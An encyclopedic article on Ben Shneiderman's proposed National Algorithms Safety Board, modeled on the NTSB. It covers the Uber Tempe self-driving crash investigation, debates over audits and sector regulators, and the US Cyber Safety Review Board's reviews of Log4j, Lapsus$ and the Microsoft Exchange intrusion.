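# The National Algorithms Safety Board: Ben Shneiderman's proposal for an NTSB for algorithms

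## How the US transportation safety board investigates, shown on the Tempe crash

The National Algorithms Safety Board is a proposed public body that would investigate serious failures of algorithms and publish its findings. The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed it in 2016 and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency best known for investigating plane crashes. His plan for independent oversight also included reviewing systems before they go into use and monitoring them while they run.

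The NTSB, the model for Shneiderman's proposal, works out why accidents happen and recommends changes. It cannot write safety rules, fine companies or order recalls.

### The agency and its powers

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in 1974. The department regulates much of the transport system and runs part of it, so an honest accident report will sometimes find fault with the department. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes Congress's finding that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The separation still matters. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board traced the accident to Boeing's failures in training and oversight. It listed weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration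 (FAA), which is part of the department, as a contributing factor.

The NTSB is a small agency. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 a year earlier, and annual funding of $145 million. The agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents each year and assists with about 450 abroad. Its board has five seats, one of them vacant in April 2026. The president nominates the members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Staff complete most reports under delegated authority, and the members adopted 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency issued in 2025.

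The law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident. It chooses which highway crashes to investigate, looking for those that have national significance or involve new technology. In 2025 it produced 1,357 aviation reports and seven highway reports.

Federal law lets the board subpoena documents and testimony, but much of its information comes through what it calls the party system. Companies and public bodies with relevant technical knowledge take part in the fact-finding under the board's direction. For example, when a Ford running on partial automation hit a stopped car in San Antonio in 2024, the NTSB made Ford and the city's police department parties. A party supplies engineers and data, but the board alone decides on the cause. This arrangement could make investigators depend on the company with the most to lose. The board can discipline parties, and in April 2018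 it removed Tesla from an inquiry after the company had published its own account of a fatal crash.

The board puts its evidence in a public docket and debates major reports in open session, as the NTSB chair reminded the audience at a March 2026 meeting. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash, an investigation is a fact-finding proceeding with "no adverse parties" and is not meant to settle anyone's rights or liabilities. A federal statute also bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. The usual argument for the bar is that people speak more freely when their words will not reappear in a damages claim. Others can still pursue fault. In the Tempe case, Arizona prosecutors made their own examination and concluded that Uber was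 not criminally liable, Smart Cities Dive reported.

### What happened in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

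The NTSB learned of the crash the next day and sent specialists in vehicles, roads, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. Uber, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation became parties to the investigation. In May 2018 the board issued a preliminary report, which gave the main facts but no probable cause, as Fortune (2018) noted. It released the docket, which ran to more than 400 pages according to Fortune (2019), in November 2019, two weeks before the members met to decide on the cause. The final report came twenty months after the crash.

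The case was unusually well documented. Uber handed over the recorded data for the whole trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. Investigators could check part of this against Volvo's own recorders, which had captured the car's movements separately, and the two sets agreed. That is a partial answer to the worry about relying on the company. It covers speed and braking, though; for the software's classifications there was no second source. From Uber's data the NTSB built this timeline:

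| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and moving along the left lane |
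| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alert sounds; software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

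The car slowed slightly before the last moment because its planned route included a right turn, not because of Herzberg.

### Why the car did not brake

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but for the next 4.4 seconds the software tracked her without recognizing an emergency. It failed to recognize one because of how it predicted movement. It estimated where an object would go from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as standing still. The design also did not allow for jaywalkers. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either motionless or traveling up the next lane.

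A second group of choices governed braking. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (about 0.71 g), or for braking to build up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could have caused violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it applied its maximum permitted braking only if this could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact.

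Even without the pause, the car could not have reached the braking limit of 7 meters per second squared before impact. With the build-up of braking limited to 5 meters per second cubed, that would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the software recognized the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies' reasons were that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic, but the simulated impacts were much slower than the actual one, at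 39 mph.

### The operator and the company

This left the operator as the main protection. Video from inside the car showed her looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's status. But records showed that the tablet had logged no interaction near the time of the crash and that a streaming service had been playing a television show on her account throughout the trip. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the streetlights would have let an attentive driver see Herzberg in time.

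The board then asked why nobody had caught the habit earlier. Uber had originally put two people in each car, but cut this to one in the autumn of 2017. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, though the reviews it did carry out up to February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division. State oversight was even weaker. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators found Arizona's bodies had gathered no safety information from self-driving companies.

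On November 19, 2019, the board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that three failures at Uber contributed to the crash: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It cited two other factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

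A statement of probable cause tends to name the last person who could have prevented the accident. Here that was the operator, whose job was to watch a system that had driven the same route successfully 73 times with her aboard. The rest of the report does much to correct this emphasis. Its findings fault the software's limits and the braking design, and the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash had been "predictable and avoidable". Still, a headline reporting only the probable cause would have left out the software's role.

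None of the six recommendations was for a change to the code, which Uber had already changed by then. Investigators had told the company about problems as they found them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions after reclassification, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block and no longer suppressed braking. Uber had also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 meters per second cubed, so a car could reach its maximum permitted braking in about a third of a second. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again carried two people. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision, though this tested it only on the accident Uber's engineers knew best.

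### What became of the recommendations

The six recommendations dealt with who should check a test program before its vehicles go on the road. The outcomes below come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and from replies by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
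| NHTSA | Require companies testing driving software on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
| Arizona | Require an application for testing, with a plan to manage crash risk and operator inattention | No closing date listed |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closing date listed |
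| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states about the crash and encourage both of the steps asked of Arizona | NTSB closed it in December 2020 |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Complete a safety management system | NTSB closed it in April 2024 |

The board closes a recommendation when it is satisfied, but also when it gives up. Its list shows when it closed each one, but not for which reason. By the time it closed the last of the six recommendations, another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

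NHTSA refused to make self-assessments compulsory. Companies could already publish them voluntarily, and sixteen had done so by November 2019, though an NTSB investigator quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) said some "read like marketing brochures". NHTSA (2020) answered that developers had no agreed way of evaluating such information for safety, that the voluntary approach was the quickest route to transparency, and that it would reconsider once there was more consensus. The objection has some merit, since a compulsory report that nobody knows how to evaluate may be mere paperwork. But by refusing, the agency also lost reports from which it might have learned how to evaluate them.

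The board also investigated similar crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a truck near Williston, Florida. Another died in Mountain View, California, five days after the Tempe crash. The board concluded that drivers using partial automation stop watching the road, and that sensing their hands on the wheel is a poor way to tell whether they are paying attention. It asked carmakers to prevent the systems from being used in conditions they were not designed for and to find a better way to monitor attention. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, wrote to Tesla in October 2021 that the five other carmakers that received these recommendations had replied, but Tesla had not.

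The NTSB also asked federal agencies for driver-monitoring standards, recording of the data needed to reconstruct a crash, checks on carmakers' safeguards, and an evaluation of Autopilot for defects. NHTSA (2020) asked the board to close the Autopilot request as "Reconsidered". The NTSB lists nine recommendations on automated driving to federal agencies from these three investigations, including the two from Tempe. All nine are also on NHTSA's list of open recommendations, which has entries up to January 2024.

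A recommendation can be partly met while its entry is still open. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driving automation, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after a NHTSA investigation of Autopilot. Both steps go some way toward what the board had wanted, but it is hard to tell whether its recommendations prompted them.

On March 31, 2026, the NTSB (2026) completed its inquiry into two crashes that killed three people in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both involved Fords running on BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation. The NTSB found that overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes, and in the Philadelphia case it also cited the driver's impairment from alcohol. It called for performance standards and closer oversight, six years after asking for standards on driver monitoring. The two crashes were the only ones described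 as involving driving automation in the agency's table of major highway investigations open at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the agency opened another investigation, into Waymo's driverless taxis, which had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

### Does a board that cannot compel change anything?

Despite the nine open entries, the NTSB's overall record suggests that a board without power to compel can still be effective. The NTSB reports that recipients carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That percentage overstates the board's success, because a recommendation that an agency resists can stay open, and so uncounted, for decades; NHTSA's list has one from 1999. But even if all 1,143 recommendations open in September 2025 counted as failures, the share would still be about three quarters.

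The average hides differences between modes of transport. The NTSB had 454 recommendations open on highways and 300 in aviation, although it had issued almost equal numbers in the two fields over the previous year (45 and 46). But in 2025 the board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and eight as unacceptable, while the highway figures were 56 and three. The record on automated driving is therefore poor compared with highway recommendations as well as the average.

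The Eno Center for Transportation points out that the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but need not follow them, and that it rejects many of them because of cost. A federal agency has to weigh costs against benefits before it issues a safety rule, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so, so a refusal can be reasonable.

The more important difference is probably how much regulation already exists. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before anyone can sell it, so when the board makes a recommendation, the agency already has detailed rules to amend and the authority to enforce them. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the board was asking NHTSA to create standards for driving automation where none existed. Recommendations seem to work much better when they correct a system of regulation than when they substitute for one.

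Companies can also act without waiting for a regulator, as Uber did. The NTSB counted 356 safety improvements in 2025 that came about without a formal recommendation, 320 of them in aviation. But this depends on the company being willing to listen, and Uber had a dead pedestrian, a suspended test program and investigators in its offices. When a company is unwilling, someone else needs the power to force a change. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, over the same kind of behavior that the NTSB was already examining. Unlike the NTSB's investigation, NHTSA's can end in a recall. A board for all kinds of algorithms would often have no agency with that kind of power to turn to.

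## What Shneiderman proposed, 2016 to 2023

In November 2016, Shneiderman published an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that called for independent oversight of important algorithms before they go into use, while they run and after they fail. He proposed the board only for the last stage, to investigate failures.

Shneiderman came to the subject from interface design. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated* credits him with early work on the hyperlink and the touchscreen keyboard, and notes that he is not an expert in machine learning. Interface designers have long argued that the user should stay in control, and he applied the same principle to algorithms. In a June 2017 radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he called computers "no more intelligent than a wooden pencil",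 which makes whoever uses them responsible for the result. When software causes harm, he wanted investigators to look for the people who designed, sold or operated it.

### Faulty, biased and malicious algorithms

The title of the PNAS article warns of "faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms". Quartz's examples of faulty ones are stock-market flash crashes, in which automated trading sends prices plunging within minutes, and Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. French investigators found that ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Quartz and the host of Science Friday both attributed the crash simply to a failure of the autopilot. The investigators' account is a good argument for Shneiderman's board, since a better autopilot would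 not have taught the pilots to recognize a stall.

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a May 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman addressed bias by quoting the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's complaint that some algorithms "slam doors in the face of millions of people" and offer no appeal. His 2023 essay in The Hill, *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, also raised the possibility that terrorists or political oppressors would deliberately use algorithms to do harm. The NTSB is a weak model for dealing with deliberate harm, because the FBI takes over as lead investigator when a crash turns out to be a deliberate crime.

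### Oversight before, during and after

Shneiderman based each form of oversight on institutions that already existed.

| Form of oversight | When it happens | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning oversight | Before a system is built or put into use | Zoning boards, planning commissions, environmental impact statements |
| Continuous monitoring | While the system operates | The Federal Reserve's supervision of banks |
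| Retrospective analysis | After a failure | The NTSB |

Shneiderman explained planning oversight on Science Friday by comparing it to building a house. A zoning board reviews the plans, and an inspector later checks the finished building and issues a certificate of occupancy. Both steps depend on a building code, and he thought comparable rules for algorithms would take "a decade or more" to develop, industry by industry. Bank supervision also depends on rules, and on the power to make a bank change its practices. An investigation requires much less, because investigators can work out why a system failed even if nobody has yet agreed on how to build such systems. The board is therefore the part of the plan that could start soonest.

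In the PNAS article, Shneiderman proposed a board that could investigate but not regulate. He also allowed for a voluntary start led by industry. That would avoid the wait for Congress, but a voluntary board would depend on companies' goodwill when they had the most to hide. Uber cooperated with the Tempe investigation, but the agency investigating it could have subpoenaed its records.

Press accounts have often given the board the other tasks as well. Quartz wrote that it would provide "both ongoing and retroactive oversight", and the host of Science Friday introduced it as "a regulatory body". Shneiderman corrected the host's description at the end of the interview, after a caller suggested professional standards as an alternative to a regulatory commission. He said that the NTSB "is not a regulatory agency" and that a body that only investigated failures would be worth having. He accepted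 that planning oversight "gets you closer" to regulation, which is how people usually see it. The confusion is understandable, because he had begun the interview by discussing zoning boards and building inspectors and mentioned the NTSB only later.

### How much power the board would have

The PNAS article left open how strong an investigator the board should be. In the Turing lecture, Shneiderman said its independence, subpoena power and power to enforce recommendations could vary. When Science Friday's host asked about the board's powers, he said it should have enough to investigate failures, "possibly subpoena power", and should work openly and publish its reports. He left undecided whether anyone would have to follow its recommendations.

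Subpoena power would give the board more information for its investigations, but the power to enforce its recommendations would make it a regulator. It would then have to weigh the cost of each change, as NHTSA does and the NTSB does not, and companies would have reason to treat the board's engineers as opponents.

Shneiderman ended the lecture with a short list of ways to make responsibility clearer. He wanted companies to report failures openly, and he wanted an end to "hold harmless" contracts, in which the customer agrees not to hold the developer liable if the software fails. He said on the radio that existing liability law was probably good enough, but that such contracts kept it from working.

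This part of the plan fits poorly with the NTSB model, in which accident reports can't be used as evidence in damages suits. Without hold-harmless clauses, a software company would face more lawsuits after a failure and have more reason to be guarded with investigators. The two ideas can work together if the law gives the algorithm board's reports the same protection and leaves injured people free to find their own evidence. Shneiderman's list also included "open adversarial reviews", but an NTSB investigation has no adverse parties. An adversarial review might suit a proposed system, which somebody should argue against, but after a failure it could discourage the cooperation that the party system relies on.

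### A flight recorder for every algorithm

Shneiderman pointed out on Science Friday that aircraft carry flight data recorders, which give investigators evidence, but that there was no standard for how an algorithm should log its activity. There were also no tools for searching a log of a million or a billion lines for the cause of a failure. GeekWire reported that he called for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm" at a 2019 policy workshop at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle.

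He usually called such a record an audit trail. His paper *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommends using audit trails to study near misses as well as failures. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than accidents and show what prevented harm.

The Tempe timeline shows how much investigators can learn from a good record, but a hiring program has no obvious equivalent of speed and braking. At a minimum, its audit trail would have to contain each application, the score, the version of the program that produced it and what the recruiter then did. If the program learned its rules from data, investigators would also need a working copy of that version to find out why it gave a particular score. They could then change one detail of an application and see whether the score changed.

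Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) made audit trails part of a broader plan in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, which proposed that independent auditors examine highly automated systems. The auditors would review a company's risk assessment, the audit trails from the system in operation, and whether the system followed each jurisdiction's rules. The twenty authors included Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. They argued that earlier statements of principle had often proved impractical because implementing and enforcing them cost too much.

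The proposed assessments and audits were modeled on financial auditing. According to UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), an account from Shneiderman's institute at the University of Maryland, they would become an annual routine within companies. Insurers would encourage compliance, for example by charging less to cover self-driving cars with a documented safety record. Courts would clarify who was responsible for what, and governments could later make audits compulsory.

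An annual audit can find a weakness before anybody gets hurt, which the NTSB can seldom do. But in financial auditing, the company being audited pays the auditor, and audit quality is uneven even under a regulator's oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess leading AI companies, cites a report by the US regulator of auditors that found deficiencies in 40 percent of audits in 2022, the second annual rise in a row. Auditors of algorithms would also have fewer detailed standards to apply than financial auditors do.

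### From one board to many overseers

By October 2020 the board was no longer at the center of Shneiderman's plans. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) lists fifteen recommendations. Five are for software teams and include audit trails, bias testing and interfaces that explain a program's decisions. Five are for company management and include extensive reporting of failures and near misses. The other five are for independent oversight of an industry by government, accounting firms, insurers, civil society groups and professional bodies. None of the fifteen is a national safety board, though one could fall under government intervention. A later review, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), describes government regulation as a separate fourth level of his scheme, which gives it more prominence than the 2020 list does.

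In 2023 he helped the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, with a brief on safer algorithmic systems. According to Curry's *ACM Pushes For Safety Culture In Algorithm Design*, the brief called for better testing, audits and monitoring, and for oversight from inside and outside the organizations concerned. It also urged companies to replace "moving fast and breaking things" with a culture of safety.

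Shneiderman raised the idea again in The Hill that March, this time asking whether a National Algorithms Safety Board could do for algorithms what the NTSB had done for aviation. He opened with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. He also asked whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Federal Communications Commission could take on the work instead, or whether accounting firms could audit algorithms and insurers could guide their developers. At a Washington event later that year, he favored having government agencies lead, with help from auditors and insurers, and said that the job would take fifty years and "lots of players".

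He has since co-chaired four National Academies workshops on the human and organizational side of managing AI risks. The University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI* describes the workshops, which drew on a voluntary risk-management framework from the US Department of Commerce.

This broader plan is easier to begin, since accountants and insurers can start without an act of Congress. But none of the additional overseers would give the public a full account of a serious failure, independent of the company, as the board was meant to do. Insurers care about losses that lead to claims, and people wrongly rejected by a hiring program seldom file one. Auditors report first to their clients. Civil society groups can publish whatever they find but have no right to see a company's records.

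### Sector agencies or one board

The question about existing agencies was also the main objection to the board. New and Castro (2018) discuss calls for an independent commission to regulate algorithms in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The center thinks agencies that already know an industry are better placed to oversee its algorithms than a single body would be. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has taken the same side. People who understand how a trading program fails may know nothing about a program that reads X-rays.

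The flash crash of May 2010 supports this view. Within five months, the SEC and the futures market regulator published a joint report that traced the plunge to a large automated sell order in a nervous market. A general board probably could not have done this faster. But in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing deceptive orders, which the two agencies had not identified as a cause.

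At the 2019 workshop, Shneiderman replied that the board need not work exactly like the NTSB. It might be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who joined other agencies' investigations in health care, highway safety, financial markets and consumer protection. Each agency would supply knowledge of its industry, and the team would add skills that apply across industries, such as testing a learned model or reconstructing a failure from logs. The NTSB already combines specialties similarly, since it covers ships and pipelines as well as aircraft.

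Such a team could lose its independence. Shneiderman told Science Friday that Congress had been wise to make the NTSB independent of other agencies. A team that joined inquiries only at the FDA's invitation could not choose its own cases and would find it awkward to criticize the FDA. To stay independent, it would need the right to open cases and publish its own findings.

Sector agencies also leave gaps. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* examines NarxCare, a program that gives American doctors a score for a patient's risk from opioids. The program does not meet the FDA's current definition of medical device software, so the agency does not review it before use. A growing number of reports describe patients who could not get pain treatment because of their scores. A board could still investigate these cases, but it would then have to ask the FDA or Congress to act.

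Participants at the 2023 event, which the Center for Data Innovation hosted with the R Street Institute, took a position somewhere between the two. The University of Maryland's *Academics Call for Dedicated Agency for AI Regulation* reports that they thought agencies such as the FAA and the SEC were well placed to understand AI in their own fields, but also agreed that a dedicated agency could make systems safer through strict rules before deployment. Such an agency would be a regulator, though, and the case against a single regulator is stronger than the case against a single investigator, because a company can get conflicting orders from two regulators, whereas investigators would at worst disagree in their explanations.

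### Approval and investigation

A dedicated regulator that also investigated failures would face another difficulty. The lawyer Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed an agency that would have to approve certain classes of algorithm before anyone could sell them. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not cope with the harms that complex algorithms cause, and that the task required expert judgment, national uniformity and independence from politics.

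Suppose Tutt's agency approves a program for diagnosing strokes, and the program then misses hundreds of them. The agency's investigators would have to ask whether their own colleagues had overlooked a flaw in the tests. Even honest investigators might prefer to blame a hospital for misusing the program. Congress removed a similar conflict when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

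The objection applies to the board as Quartz described it, with ongoing review among its duties, but not to the board in the PNAS article, which leaves approval and monitoring to others. It would also apply to the PNAS board if that board could enforce its recommendations, an option Shneiderman left open in 2017. If a company changed its software on the board's orders, the board would be partly responsible for any later failure of that software. The NTSB faces a mild form of this problem when a company follows its advice, but the company or its regulator makes the final decision.

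Independent audits raise a similar conflict of interest. A firm that has certified a system every year is a poor choice to investigate that system's failure, because a candid report might expose the firm to a lawsuit. So more auditing would not remove the need for a separate investigator, and might increase it.

### Harm without a crash

The hardest problem for the analogy is that many harmful algorithms never cause anything like a crash. The NTSB can begin investigating when an aircraft crashes. When a lending or hiring program is biased, each decision can look reasonable, and the harm is visible only in statistics across many decisions.

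Suppose an employer uses a program to score applicants and interviews everyone above a fixed score. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, who are equally qualified on the whole. The program passes 300 people from A and 210 from B, so B's pass rate is 0.7 times A's. US guidelines from 1978 took a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. If the program treated the two groups alike, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. With only 20 applicants in each group, 6 passes against 4 would give an even lower ratio, but a difference like that often occurs by chance. A small employer might therefore never detect the problem from its own records.

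Investigators next look for the cause. Suppose the program deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. Investigators remove the deduction from a saved copy of the program and run it on the same applications. Now 310 people from A and 280 from B pass. The difference between the groups falls from 90 to 30, so the deduction explains two-thirds of it, and investigators have to look for other causes of the rest. The NTSB used the same kind of reasoning about Uber's braking delay, but here it requires the saved program and all 2,000 applications.

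Complaints would be a poor way to discover any of this. The program rejected 790 people in group B, and only 70 of them would have passed without the deduction. If one of the 790 complained and an investigator examined only that case, the odds would be about ten to one that the deduction had not changed the outcome.

The recruiters who use the program may not notice either. In a hiring experiment reported in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants edited a biased program's scores in much the same way as those of a program that made random errors. People with more favorable attitudes toward the affected applicants seemed more likely to notice the bias and correct for it. But someone can correct individual scores without realizing that the errors form a pattern, and so would not know to report it to a board.

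One answer is to rely more on the other forms of oversight. A response to Shneiderman in *Maintaining Control Over AI* (Issues in Science and Technology) recommends public reporting and a formal review before an organization introduces a system that affects people's chances in hiring, education or public services. Regulators can also look for bias across a whole market. In Senate testimony, the computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2023) cited options that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had outlined for preventing algorithmic bias in home valuations.

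A board could still be useful if it treated a suspicious pattern as an accident. A monitor would report that a lender's approval rates had diverged, and the board would investigate why, with access to the model and the applications. The NTSB already studies safety problems common to many accidents. But starting with the board alone would achieve little for this kind of harm, because the board could not know where to look without continuous monitoring.

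Even then, the evidence might be incomplete. An employer could answer that gaps in employment predict poor performance, and the investigators could not easily check, because the employer has performance records only for the people it hired. Lenders likewise have repayment records only for people who received loans. US mortgage lenders must collect and report data on applicants' race, but the rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race for most other consumer loans. An investigator looking for racial bias in car loans or credit cards would have to estimate each applicant's race from clues such as surname and address.

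## Two boards built on the same model: US cyber reviews and British automated-vehicle inspectors

Nobody has set up the board Shneiderman proposed, but two governments have tried to apply accident investigation to software. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board studied major hacking incidents from 2022 until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A 2024 British law provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, though that part does not appear to have taken effect.

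### How the cyber board worked

In 2020 Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. President Joe Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order creating the board, with the NTSB as its stated model.

The board had a task like the NTSB's but few of its resources or powers. Its members had other jobs, and it had a small support team instead of full-time investigators. It could not issue subpoenas. Because it was created by executive order instead of statute, any president could end it.

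CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists 15 people from government and the private sector in 2024. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect federal civilian networks. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, was the deputy chair. The other members included officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and people from security companies. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the homeland security secretary had delegated the choice of standing members to CISA's director, so the official responsible for preventing attacks on federal networks chose the people who would investigate them.

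The president or the homeland security secretary could ask for a review. The board also had to review an attack whenever the government formed a special group to coordinate its response, as it had after SolarWinds. The report went to the secretary and the president, and the public received a version without classified or confidential material.

### Three reviews

The board's first report, in July 2022, covered Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. A flaw let attackers take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, and recommended better tracking of software components and more investment in security.

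Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that the report had been well received. But some commentators thought the review had come too soon after the flaw's discovery, while companies were still dealing with it, and that its recommendations were broad compared with the NTSB's. Government and industry gave more support to free software afterward, though Herr thought the flaw itself might have prompted this more than the report had.

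The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into several large companies. One of their methods was SIM swapping, in which an attacker gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number and then receives the victim's login codes by text message. The board found that simple, familiar techniques had defeated well-funded defenses, and urged companies to stop relying on codes sent by text.

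Critics asked why the board had reviewed a group that the industry already knew well. Still, of the board's first two reviews, this one had the clearer result. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against SIM swapping, its chairwoman noted that the board had recommended action and said, "That is exactly what we do today." The FCC already regulated phone companies, so it could act on the recommendation. The NTSB has had the same advantage in aviation, where a regulator can act on its recommendations.

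The third review examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, the company's email service for organizations. Chinese hackers read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. When someone logs in, the service issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft key from 2016 and signed their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems made it work for organizations' accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with more expensive licenses, so many other victims had no comparable records.

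In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had kept the old key in service and had not detected its theft. In September 2023, the company published a theory that the key had leaked through a crash report. It later found no evidence of this, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly. The board never learned how the hackers got the key.

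That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft also tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The report was probably not the only reason, because Russian hackers had broken into the email of Microsoft's leaders a few months earlier.

### Missing cases and competing interests

By the time of the January 2024 Senate hearing, the board had published two reviews and was working on a third. Herr's main criticism was that it had never investigated SolarWinds, although the executive order required it to. His guesses at the reason were that a review might have exposed weaknesses in the government's own security, or that the board might have been unable to get the evidence without subpoenas.

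Either explanation would be a serious weakness in a board meant to resemble the NTSB. The omission may also have done harm. The SolarWinds hackers had made heavy use of weaknesses in Microsoft's login systems, and Lapsus$ had also exploited login systems. An early review of SolarWinds might have drawn attention to these systems before the 2023 intrusion, though it might not have uncovered the problem with the 2016 key.

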